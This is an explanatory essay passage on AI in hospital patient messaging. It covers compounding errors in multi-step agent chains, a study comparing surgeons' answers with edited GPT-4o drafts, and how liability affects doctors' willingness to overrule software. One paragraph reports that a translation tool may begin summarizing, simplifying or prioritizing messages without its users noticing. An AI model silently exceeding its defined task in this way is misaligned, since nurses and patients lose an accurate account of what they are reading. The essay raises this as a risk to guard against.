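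### Errors in a chain of AI steps

AI agents carry out several steps toward a goal, and a final check may not reveal errors made along the way. Briva-Iglesias describes a portal message that might pass through six steps: identifying the language, translating, judging urgency, looking up medical information, drafting a reply and routing it to the right team. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all six are right only about 89% of the time.

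Suppose a patient who has just had surgery writes in Spanish, "No he podido orinar desde ayer" ("I haven't been able to urinate since yesterday"). The translation step drops the "No", so the next step treats the patient as able to urinate and marks the message as routine. The system drafts a reply calling this good news and puts it in a queue that a nurse opens the following afternoon, a day too late. She compares the reply with the English message and finds that they match. She can't detect the error without the Spanish original.

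Interpreters who work in relay have the same problem. A good translation record keeps every intermediate text, which lets someone find the faulty step afterwards. To protect the patient, the hospital also needs a check before any step that delays or discards a message. It could have a second system rate urgency directly from the Spanish, and send the message to a person at once if either system rates it as urgent.

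Limits on what an AI tool does are especially important here. Briva-Iglesias warns that a tool people regard as a translation assistant may also start to summarize, simplify or prioritize without their noticing. A nurse who believes she is reading a full translation won't look for what a summary left out. Each step therefore needs a defined task and a point at which the tool stops and asks a person, much as an interpreter asks a speaker to repeat a number.

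Few studies have tested such chains in real clinics, and Briva-Iglesias finds that the ideas go further than the evidence supports. A hospital would have to test the whole chain, not just each step separately, by sending realistic messages through it and checking the results, including which messages never reach anyone.

### When AI is more accurate than its checker

People who rely on a human check assume that the checker can improve the message. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of answering 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Nine eye surgeons in India wrote some answers from scratch, edited GPT-4o's drafts of others, and gave GPT-4o instructions for revising still others. Other surgeons in the group then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them.

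| | Written from scratch | Edited directly | Changed by instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a harmful rating, out of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Average time in seconds | 52 | 28 | 46 |

The answers that started as AI drafts were significantly more accurate, more complete and less harmful. When editing directly, the surgeons left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged, so most of those answers were GPT-4o's. According to the scoping review of portal messages, other researchers have also found that AI replies to patients are often rated as highly as clinicians' replies, or higher.

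The study didn't include unreviewed drafts, so it can't show whether the surgeons' changes helped. The surgeons' own answers were also very short, perhaps because they disliked typing them, and short answers are likely to get lower ratings for completeness. But doctors who type replies between patients may also keep their answers short.

Most of the time saved came from drafts that the surgeons didn't change. Those took about 21 seconds each, roughly enough to read the text once. Edited drafts took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing an answer. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept GPT-4o's "one week" because it was "not completely wrong".

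As AI improves, a reviewer can do more harm than good. Let p be the share of drafts that contain a harmful error, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and i the share of correct drafts that the reviewer makes harmful. Review reduces the number of harmful messages only if:

p × c > (1 − p) × i

If 6% of drafts are harmful and doctors catch a third of them, review helps as long as doctors spoil fewer than about 1 in 47 correct drafts. If only 1% are harmful, the limit is about 1 in 300. A doctor who rewrites many good drafts from memory could easily exceed that limit.

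A checker who is less accurate than the AI overall can still catch its errors if she has information it lacks. GPT-4o wrote that cataract patients should fast for six hours. A surgeon corrected this because the operation usually requires only local anesthesia and two hours of fasting. GPT-4o also wrote that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye, but they do use needles for some steps. Mr. Ellis's doctor may be less accurate than the software on drug interactions, but she may remember that another clinic started his blood thinner last week.

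The checker's job could therefore become narrower as the software improves. She would concentrate on facts about the patient and on local practice, and leave wording alone unless it could mislead. When she disagrees on a point of general medicine, she would look it up or ask a colleague before changing the draft. Similarly, when two doses don't match, Pilar asks the doctor which one is right instead of choosing herself.

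Liability could discourage this kind of independence. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when AI had flagged the bleed. Doctors who expect to be judged this way have a reason to go along with the software even when they think it is wrong. The share fell to 49% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, so a hospital that measures its software's errors can also help explain why a doctor overruled it.

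In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer may therefore protect the doctor as well as the patient. It takes longer, so hospitals would probably have to reserve it for messages in which an error could cause serious harm.
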